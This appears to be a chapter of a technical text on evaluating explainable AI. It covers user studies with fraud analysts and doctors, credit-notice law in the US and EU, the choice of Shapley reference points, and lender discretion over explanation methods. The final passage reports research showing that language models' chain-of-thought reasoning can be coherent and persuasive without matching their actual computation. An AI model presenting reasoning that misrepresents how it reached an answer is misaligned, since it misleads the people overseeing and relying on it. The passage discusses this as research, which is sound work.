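*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a real one. People looked at photographs of meals while a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four meals it classed as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people recruited online predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received the AI's advice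 with explanations, 19 received the advice alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Example meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by, proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, real task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions of the AI, proxy task | 64% | 64% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right, real task | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong, real task | 63% | 48% |

The proxy task wrongly predicted which explanations people would prefer and did not show the one large difference in performance. In the real task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although these left them more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the tasks require different amounts of effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can simply accept the AI's advice.

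Explanations improved accuracy in this experiment, from 68% for people who had only the AI's advice to 74% for people who also saw explanations. But the AI alone would have scored 75%. The participants were laypeople and the researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much LIME or SHAP would help a professional.

A simplified task is more useful if it requires the same skill as the job. For example, loan officers need to know when to distrust a score. Following a suggestion by Liao and colleagues, a lender could ask its loan officers to identify uncertain predictions using only the explanations.

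### Three experiments on fraud detection

The strongest test of an explanation measures the decisions people make with it in the real task. An unusual series of such experiments, all involving researchers at the company Feedzai, studied fraud detection. Online shops often use a model to approve purchases with low risk scores and block those with high ones. Human analysts review the purchases in between, where the model is least certain.

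Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to review past purchases from one online retailer. The analysts first saw only the data on each purchase, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six features chosen by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. The analysts reviewed 200 purchases in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method.

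The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. With data alone they were right 62% of the time. Adding the score reduced this to 51%. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, so this was barely better than guessing. Explanations brought accuracy back to between 57% and 60%, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. If we treat the decisions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for SHAP's gain runs from about zero to 18 percentage points. The team had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

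*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts in a more realistic setup. It kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. It also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp. Each of the seven conditions had 500 purchases.

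They replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, called percent dollar regret. With their estimates of the costs, it is

(0.8 × value of legitimate purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

The value of 4 is the sum of the sale (1) and future business worth three times as much (3). Blocking a good customer loses, on average, half of the sale (0.5) and a tenth of the future business (0.3), for a total of 0.8. Approving a fraudulent sale costs three times its value, partly because it attracts more fraud.

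This measure matters because accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts in any condition of the experiment. If frauds and legitimate purchases had the same average value, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, which is worse than in any condition.

| Analysts saw | Jesus: accuracy | Jesus: seconds | Amarasinghe: accuracy | Amarasinghe: seconds | Amarasinghe: regret |
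|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

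This time the score made analysts both faster and more accurate, though regret hardly changed. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, each of which counted as ten extra minutes. None of the three real explanation methods significantly changed accuracy or regret compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made decisions significantly slower. The differences are too small to rank the methods, but LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the method with the worst financial result.

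The analysts caught fraud about as well with the fake explanations as with the real ones. They could tell the two apart, since they reported less confidence and rated the information as much worse when the features were random or irrelevant. With the score alone, they said they were sure of 24% of their decisions. This rose to 36% with LIME and 33% with TreeInterpreter, but their performance did not improve.

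The two experiments disagree about the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other. The artificial fraud rate may be responsible, because analysts who expect little fraud will approve too much when half of the purchases are fraudulent. The experiments don't really contradict each other about explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but in that study Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

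Both experiments had only three analysts, who went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the differences. One analyst stopped reading the explanations when they didn't make sense, while another double-checked each one. The larger samples in the second experiment put SHAP's effect on accuracy within about 5 points of zero, which rules out a large benefit in this task but not a small one.

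### Eight versions of the same method

The newest experiment has more participants and compares versions of a single method. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a fraud system and from four public datasets on maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Participants saw the model's score, either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley value, in random order. The eight kinds differed only in the rule for filling in missing features, and all were shown as a bar chart of the top four features with short written reasons.

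The table gives the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and 1.5 means the odds of a correct decision, or of higher confidence, were one and a half times as high as with no explanation. For clarity, the comparison is with the average explanation. The team used a neural network to estimate the Shapley values quickly, and the last column shows how often its top feature matched that of a slower, more thorough calculation.

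| Missing features replaced with | Correct decision | Clarity | Confidence | Top feature matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 90% |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 83% |
| Any value within a range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 86% |
| Values drawn together from real records (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 82% |
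| Values from similar records (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 63% |
| Values from a counterfactual case | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 53% |
| Values from records with chosen scores | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 90% |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Several raised confidence, most clearly the conditional and counterfactual versions and the one that used average values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a computer's advice without good reason.

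This result is more worrying than the paper suggests, because the last column shows that the two versions that raised confidence most also had the wrong top feature most often, judged by their own definitions. Participants were therefore responding partly to estimation errors, which weakens the claim that the experiment isolated differences between definitions.

The experiment found that explanations did not improve accuracy, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit. For the version with the best accuracy, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, that interval means they would be right about 76% to 87% of the time with them.

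The team also tested whether metric scores predict how people respond, and found that faithfulness, stability and the other standard criteria had no positive association with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated importance on fewer features, which researchers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence. The version with the best deletion score (zero) had the lowest clarity, and the version with the best insertion score (records with chosen scores) had the second lowest.

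The experiment shows that good metric scores don't predict whether people find an explanation clear or convincing. This analysis didn't cover accuracy, however, so it leaves open whether good scores predict better decisions. No version was reliably better than the others at improving decisions, so there was little difference for the metrics to predict.

### Experiments with doctors

The medical evidence is more mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain, even though the heat maps came last and any practice effect would have favored them.

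A 2025 experiment on skin cancer diagnosis found a small benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists made diagnoses with a model's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless cases they cleared, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The published effect size implies that the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 0.6 to 5 percentage points.

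Individual results varied widely around the average, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. Some of these changes would occur by chance, because each doctor saw a limited number of cases. But a hospital can't assume that explanations will help every doctor who uses them.

The skin cancer study is better evidence for explanations than the fraud experiments, because its comparison group also had the model's predictions. It supports only one kind of explanation for one kind of image. The results for skin cancer and fraud might differ because the researchers modelled the skin cancer explanations on dermatologists' own, or because a doctor can check a highlighted feature by looking at the skin lesion. No experiment has separated these possibilities.

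Few medical studies are this informative. The 2026 review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and one of those eight is the survey of clinicians' opinions.

### Why approval can mislead

Experts may reject a true explanation, or accept a false one because it is convincing. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations of incorrect advice lead people to trust an AI system more than they should. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

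Experts may also reject a true explanation. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a complex statistical pattern that nobody in the field yet knows. An accurate explanation of that pattern would look wrong to an expert, and a test based on expert approval would count it as a failure. Explanations are supposed to help scientists discover such patterns, so the test would penalize them when they are most useful.

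One problem is that "Does this look right?" can mean either "Does the model work this way?" or "Is this a good reason for the decision?" A doctor can judge only the second. If a developer in the pneumonia project had recorded a doctor's objection to the asthma pattern as an error in the explanation, the developer would have discarded an accurate explanation and might have kept a dangerous model.

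A lender can avoid this by testing accuracy separately and asking its experts only about the reasons. When an accurate explanation surprises the experts, the lender can check whether the pattern holds in new records and whether it would still hold when the model is used as planned. The asthma pattern would pass the first check but fail the second.

Seeing explanations can also change experts' judgement. Haufe and colleagues warn of a circle in which people adjust their beliefs to fit incorrect explanations. If radiologists train with heat maps that highlight the wrong tissue, they may come to regard that tissue as important and then approve the maps. Researchers should therefore collect expert markings before the experts have seen any explanations.

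### Is usefulness enough?

One reply to these worries is that an explanation's results matter more than its truth. If doctors catch more cancers with an explanation, a hospital might not care whether it describes the network correctly. This is a reasonable position for a tool whose only purpose is to support decisions. Researchers can test whether explanations improve those decisions, and in the fraud experiments they didn't.

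Passing the test would not show that an explanation is true, though, because a list of features might help by making people slow down and look again. If random features helped as much as real ones, the lender should present the list to its staff as a reminder to look again rather than as the model's reasons.

Usefulness also depends on how often the model is wrong, as the meal experiment shows. If the AI is right a share r of the time, the expected accuracy of the people it advises is

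example meals: 78r + 63(1 − r)

ingredient lists: 81r + 48(1 − r)

The two explanations give equal results when r is 15/18, or about 83%. The example meals give better results below that point and the ingredient lists above it. The crossing point is uncertain because the 3-point difference when the AI was right was not significant. People might also behave differently with a more reliable AI. But the calculation shows that an explanation that encourages people to accept advice can look useful while the model is good and become harmful when the model gets worse. A lender's model may well get worse in a recession, when officers most need to notice its errors.

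Some uses require an explanation to be true, regardless of how decisions turn out. An applicant who pays down a card balance because of a false explanation has wasted the effort, even if the explanation helped the loan officer decide correctly. An engineer who removes a harmless input because of a false explanation has damaged the model. For these uses, testing officers' decisions can't replace testing whether the explanation is accurate.

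### Designing a study

Amarasinghe and colleagues list four requirements for a sound study: the real task with a measure of success that reflects its goals, real data, the people who normally do the work, and a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation. A lender, for example, could ask its loan officers to review past applications near the cutoff. It would have to use applications it approved, because it can't know whether refused applicants would have repaid. The results may therefore not carry over to weaker applications.

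The most important comparison group sees the model's prediction without an explanation. A well-known 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues had no such group. In that study, five anaesthetists predicted which patients would run short of oxygen during surgery, and they did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that the predictions alone might have produced the whole improvement. In the neurosurgery experiment, most of the improvement did come from the prediction.

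| Officers see | Compare with | This measures the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| Application and score | Application only | The prediction |
| Application, score and explanation | Application and score | The explanation |
| Application, score and explanation | Application, score and fake explanation | The explanation's content |

The lender should also calculate how well the score would do without an officer. Otherwise it could count the officer and model together as a success even if they do no better than the model alone.

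In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers made fake explanations by shuffling the features and their contributions, and experts then checked that none happened to make medical sense. The researchers used these explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians. Such deception is only acceptable on past cases, where it can't affect a patient or an applicant.

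Each officer should review cases from every group in random order, without seeing the same application twice. Otherwise, the lender could mistake improvement from practice for an effect of the explanation. Officers should get some training and feedback first, because the fraud analysts said that at work they learn from hearing about their mistakes. The sample should include model errors at their usual rate, and the lender should report results separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. If an explanation makes officers accept more of both kinds of advice, it has increased their trust without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

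The test should mainly measure the cost of the officers' decisions, but also record time and confidence. Interviews are useful afterwards, but officers shouldn't think aloud during the test. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the meal task, eight preferred the example meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations had apparently made them pay more attention than they normally would.

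A small study can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose officers are right 80% of the time with the score alone. The lender would need about 900 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 2,600 for a rise to 83%. These figures assume independent decisions, but decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other, so adding officers usually helps more than adding cases. By a similar calculation, a repeat of the melanoma experiment would need about 95 dermatologists for an 80% chance of detecting the original effect.

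The lender should write down its main outcome and its threshold for success before collecting any data. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026) publicly registered its hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned physicians to four groups, including one without AI advice and one with the model's standard output. If the lender tests eight versions of an explanation on several outcomes and chooses the comparison afterwards, it will probably find at least one that looks like an improvement. If the explanation doesn't beat the score alone by the chosen threshold, the lender has no good reason to show it to officers as a decision aid, although the law may still require the lender to give applicants reasons.

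## How law and purpose narrow the choice

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant a document, called an adverse action notice, that either states its reasons or says that the applicant can ask for them. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. The law on these notices settles several, but not all, of the choices that the mathematics leaves open.

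### What a credit notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*) requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send the notice. If the notice only mentions the right to ask for reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask.

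The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a scoring system makes the decision, the lender may name only factors that the system scored and may not leave out any principal reason. The comment also puts accuracy ahead of plausibility, because the lender must give the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

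This wording also means that the explanation should describe the model rather than the data. A suppressor variable, which helps the model but has no connection to default, can be a lawful reason because the system scored it, but a feature the model ignores can't be, however closely it tracks default. That counts against Shapley values with conditional removal, which can give importance to features the model never uses.

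The rule does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The rule also sets no number of reasons, although the official interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe four as a maximum, which is stricter than the official text. They also observe that principal reasons lack the precision of counterfactual explanations because the idea comes from law, not computer science.

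If an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses it after reading the file, the reasons sent to the applicant must come from the officer's review, not from an explanation of the model.

The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons. Suppose a traditional scorecard, in which more points are better, gives an applicant 15 points for credit utilization and 10 for length of credit history. Barely approved applicants average 40 and 20, so utilization is the larger shortfall, 25 points against 10. The averages for all applicants are 45 and 50, so length of history is the larger shortfall, 40 points against 30.

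Both methods assume that every factor has its own score. In the loan example, short credit history (H) and high utilization (U) add 4 points to the risk score only when they occur together, so neither has a separate score to compare with an average. The interpretation also accepts any method with "substantially similar" results, but gives no guidance on what those would be for a joint effect.

### The rule after 2025 and 2026

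The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. In a second circular on AI, issued in 2023, the agency told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately and specifically describe the decision. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

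A lender can no longer cite the circulars as current guidance, but the duty they explained still applies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation.

The CFPB then changed other parts of Regulation B but left the notice requirement in place. The final rule appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The rule amends the provisions on disparate impact (policies that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate), discouraging people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

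The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A Law360 headline, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, indicates that this is the second suit against the rule. The October suit challenges the three changes but not the notice requirement, so lenders should expect to keep writing notices whoever wins.

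### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo propose a way to choose the reasons for a refusal. They compare the refused applicant with an approved one, real or hypothetical, and use Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in log-odds among the factors. This is the same calculation as the earlier Shapley values for the loan. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the method.

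The purpose of the notice rules out some alternatives. Nair and colleagues reject LIME and similar methods when the refused and approved applicants are far apart, because a linear formula fitted around one of them may not describe the path to the other.

The researchers illustrate the procedure with a neural network trained on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. One applicant has an 85.8% estimated chance of default. The largest contributions come from the number of accounts recently past due (31%), the amount past due (29%), and the age of the applicant's oldest credit account (27%). A notice listing the top two reasons would describe the same problem twice. When the researchers group overlapping features and treat each group as one factor, missed payments get 76% and credit age becomes the second reason with 30%, while other groups get small negative shares. Whoever defines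 the groups can therefore change the notice without changing the model.

Nair and colleagues also want to restrict the model so that, for instance, more missed payments can never lower the estimated risk. This suits a notice that is allowed to name a factor without saying whether a higher or lower value would have helped. An applicant who reads "number of credit inquiries" will assume that fewer would have been better, and the restriction ensures that this is true of the model.

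### Which approved applicant to compare with

Shanklin and colleagues used this procedure to test how far a setting can justify the details of an explanation. They conclude that the lending setting supports a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval. The first official method uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Congress also wanted notices to show people where they fell short, which a comparison with an outstanding applicant does poorly.

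Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration doesn't use one. It sets each feature of the reference to the 75th percentile, which gives a 1.6% chance of default. The cutoff for approval is 25%, and one refused applicant has a 29.4% chance. In log-odds, that applicant is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the cutoff, so about 93% of the difference being explained is between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

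Choosing a reference near the threshold can also change the reasons in the loan example. The Shapley values ranked delinquency (D) and recent inquiries (Q) highest when the refused applicant, who scores 9.5, was compared with someone who has none of the four factors and scores 0. The table below instead compares the refused applicant with the approved applicants closest to the cutoff. Where several kinds of applicant are equally close, the table gives the average result, assuming they are equally common.

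| Lender refuses scores above | Closest approved applicants | H | U | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | D and Q, with at most one of H and U (score 5.5) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | H and U only (score 4) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | D, with at most one of H and U (score 3) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

With a cutoff of 6, the notice now lists short credit history and high utilization. That makes sense because people with a delinquency and recent inquiries can still get a loan from this lender. With a cutoff of 5, the reasons are again delinquency and inquiries.

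Comparing a refused applicant with people near the threshold still leaves open which people to use. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 approved ones just below the risk cutoff. They chose the 50 either at random or by similarity to the applicant, measured by how the model's decision trees sorted them. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and a credit utilization of 53%. Delinquency was the leading reason for the refusal when the comparison group was random. The group chosen by similarity had delinquency histories closer to the applicant's and an average utilization of 27%. With that group and the same model, the leading reason was revolving credit, the set of features that includes utilization.

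Comparing the applicant with the broad sample is closer to the official method, which averages over everyone near the passing score. Comparing them with similar applicants may be more useful if they can't undo a missed payment but can pay down a card. However, matching on delinquency tends to remove it from the explanation, so a lender that did this could leave out a principal reason, which the rule forbids.

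Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a reason for refusal from evidence of default. If applicants with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and learning this person's utilization raises the estimate to 20%, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. That factor measures the strength of utilization as evidence of default, not its contribution to the score difference. Once a lender knows about missed payments and inquiries, utilization may add little evidence, even though the model gives it a large contribution. The lender has to report factors that the system scored in the notice, so this evidence can't replace an explanation of the score.

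### How to share a joint effect

The choice of reference doesn't settle how to divide the 4 points that short credit history (H) and high utilization (U) jointly add. With a cutoff of 3.5 in the table above, inquiries have the largest Shapley value, 2.5, but correcting either H or U would lower the score more than correcting inquiries. The original comparison has the same problem, because its notice names delinquency and inquiries even though correcting H or U alone would lower the score more.

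Shanklin and colleagues worked out what standard of faithfulness the Wells Fargo procedure implies. Suppose a notice names a set N of k factors, and a tester replaces a set T of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. Choosing the factors with the largest Baseline Shapley values is the same as choosing the N with the highest

correlation between s(x) − s(x without T) and |N ∩ T| / k

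The test correlates the fall in the score with the share of the named factors that the tester replaced. With four factors, each set of one or three gets twice the weight of each set of two. In the original comparison, the correlation is 0.69 for the notice naming D and Q and 0.43 for the notice naming H and U. So the procedure passes a definite test of faithfulness, and anyone who objects to its notice has to object to the test.

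Sharing joint effects between factors avoids the double counting in occlusion. It also credits both factors when either alone would trigger a penalty, whereas testing one correction at a time would credit neither.

There are also reasons not to use this method for notices. A notice contains no numbers, and the lender need not say how much each factor mattered, so it gains little from numbers that add up to the right total. The rule requires the actual principal reasons but doesn't define them as the largest shares of a difference. A notice is also supposed to help people find mistakes, but one about delinquency and inquiries wouldn't lead this applicant to the error in their utilization record.

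Shanklin and colleagues leave the dispute open, since the objection to sharing doesn't lead to a rule that works in every case. A lender can sometimes avoid the dispute. The loan has only four factors, so the notice could list them all and stay within the official advice. The lender could also treat H and U as one group, which would get 4 points and rank first. But Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's contribution doesn't show which of its features to name, and the applicant needs to know which record to check.

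With a real model of several dozen features, the lender has to choose. Correcting errors seems to matter more when one corrected entry would reverse the decision, because the person would otherwise lose a loan they should have had. A lender that uses Shapley values could look for such entries separately and include them among its four reasons.

### Early tests of commercial tools

Several companies sell software that selects reasons for credit notices. FinRegLab, a research organization in Washington, and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested such tools and published the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Some tools could identify features that drove refusals, even for complex models, but performance varied and no tool was best at every task.

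These results describe products from several years ago, so they don't help in choosing one now. They show that software can find features that matter to a model's decisions. To show that those features are the principal reasons, a lender would also need to choose a reference point and a rule for handling joint effects, and it could pass the same tests with different choices of both.

### What European law requires

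The EU's AI Act covers explanations for two audiences. Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organization using it, such as a bank that scores applicants, to interpret its output. They must also supply instructions that include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining that output. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

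The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date appears to stand. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed.

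The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives applicants a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough.

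This suggestion favours a counterfactual explanation, whereas the American rule requires a list of factors. With a cutoff of 6, the lender could tell the refused applicant that low utilization would have got them the loan. That would help them more than "delinquency and recent inquiries". But a longer credit history would have worked too, and the ruling doesn't specify which change to report when more than one would work.

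None of these laws names an explanation method or a test of an explanation's accuracy. The American rule comes closest because it gives two example methods and forbids citing factors that the system didn't score. The AI Act's article on accuracy covers the system's performance, not the accuracy of explanations.

Technical standards don't settle how to judge an explanation. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification from 2025, describes explanation methods and matches them to the aims of different users, but it is guidance and sets no minimum score for faithfulness. The US standards agency NIST made "explanation accuracy" one of its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) but left open how to measure it. The European standards meant to turn the AI Act's requirements into technical detail were running late, which was one reason the European Commission proposed the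 postponement.

### When the lender picks the method

Where the law leaves the choice of explanation method open, the lender usually makes it, even though the explanation is meant to expose the lender's own decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish this situation from one in which everyone wants the same thing, as when an engineer explains their own model to fix it. Unlike the engineer, a lender facing a possible complaint might gain from a flattering explanation. The lender controls the model, the method and the settings, and the applicant can't prove that a different explanation is right because no correct one is known. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't provide the transparency the law is meant to ensure in such cases.

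With a cutoff of 6, the lender may use as its reference either an applicant who has none of the four factors or one who barely passed. Comparing with the first produces delinquency and inquiries as the reasons, while comparing with the second produces credit history and utilization. The lender could choose whichever suited it and still report every number correctly. The applicant sees one short notice, which need not mention the method, and has no way to know that a different one was possible.

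The problem can arise without a bad motive. Staff may keep the software's default settings because the resulting notices attract few complaints, but people may complain less because the reasons in the notices are hard to dispute. Deliberate manipulation is also possible, as the disguised models described earlier show.

Legal liability encourages lenders to be careful, and an honest lender also wants to find the errors that make it lose good customers. But liability mainly deters lenders from giving false reasons, and here the lender is choosing between reasons that are all true in some sense.

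Bordt and colleagues' conclusion seems too broad for a simple credit model. A rule that limits notices to factors the system scored excludes some explanations, and anyone who can run the loan model on all 16 possible applications can check the rest. Their argument is strongest for large models with many correlated features, and for applicants who can't run the model.

### Fixing the method and opening the model

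One remedy is to make the lender commit to its explanation method before it sees the cases. It would have to specify the groups of features, the reference applicants, the rule for joint effects, the number of reasons and how to handle ties. Naming only "SHAP" would leave most of these choices open. Even a precise rule can select different reference applicants over time. Sudjianto and Burakov define theirs by a band of fixed width below the cutoff, and they note that recalibrating the model can change who falls inside it.

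Using the same method for every applicant stops a lender from choosing the most convenient explanation for each one, but the lender can still start by choosing the method that is most convenient overall. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing one method for all lenders, which would also make their notices comparable. The CFPB's interpretation deliberately does not prescribe one. A single method would be wrong for some models, and lenders would know which method their models had to look good under.

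The other remedy is to give outside auditors access to the model, because the notices alone let them check little more than the wording. An auditor who can run the model can replace utilization with a corrected figure and see whether the score falls. To recompute the notices, the auditor also needs the version of the model that made the decisions and the records of the reference applicants.

The auditor would need to check only a random sample of notices. If 5% of all notices listed a reason that the declared method would not have selected, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such notice. The auditor could also recompute the reasons in the sample with other permissible references and report how often the leading reason changes. If it rarely changes, the lender has had little opportunity to pick a convenient one.

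Bordt and colleagues point out that an auditor with this much access may not need the explanations, because they can test the model for discrimination directly. That is a good argument for audits, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know which record to correct. Auditors can also have a conflict of interest if the lender hires them.

Lenders may object that access would reveal trade secrets. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same arrangement would let an auditor examine a credit model without the lender having to make it public.

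Advance commitment and audits work better together. An auditor who gets different reasons can't tell an error from a permissible choice unless the lender has declared its method, and nobody outside the lender can know whether it followed that method without an audit. Neither remedy determines how to share the 4 points between credit history and utilization, but together they would at least make the lender decide once, in advance, and apply the decision to everyone.

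## Judging explanations of large language models

A lender might also use a large language model to read an applicant's bank statements and letters and recommend a decision. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. Feature attribution still works if someone picks one number to explain, such as the probability that the next word is "refuse". The features are then the words in the file instead of the four loan factors, and the tester again has to decide what to put in place of a deleted word.

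Criteria also conflict when judging explanations of language models. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, applied five explanation methods to five language models that classified film reviews and tweets. LIME did well on several measures, while layer-wise relevance propagation was best at giving different reasons for positive and negative classifications. Displaying the models' attention weights earned a nearly perfect score for consistency, but that score measures whether explanations differ between two models as much as the models' attention weights do, so a method that displays those weights does well almost by definition.

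Unlike the loan formula, a language model can generate written explanations of its answers. Researchers with access to its internal settings can also change what happens inside it and see the effect.

### The model's stated reasoning

When a user asks a language model to think step by step, it writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. For a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, it might write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and then give the perimeter as 30 cm. The model takes its earlier steps as input when it writes the next token, so the steps can affect the answer, unlike a heat map computed afterwards.

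Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn that a model's written reasoning gives a false sense of transparency, because it can be coherent and persuasive without matching the computation behind the answer. Readers have less reason to question a written rationale than a bar chart of factors, because the rationale also explains why each factor mattered. Researchers rely on such text too. The team used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7% made a central claim that depends on the text reflecting the model's real reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. These figures are only indirect evidence of how a doctor or loan officer would react.

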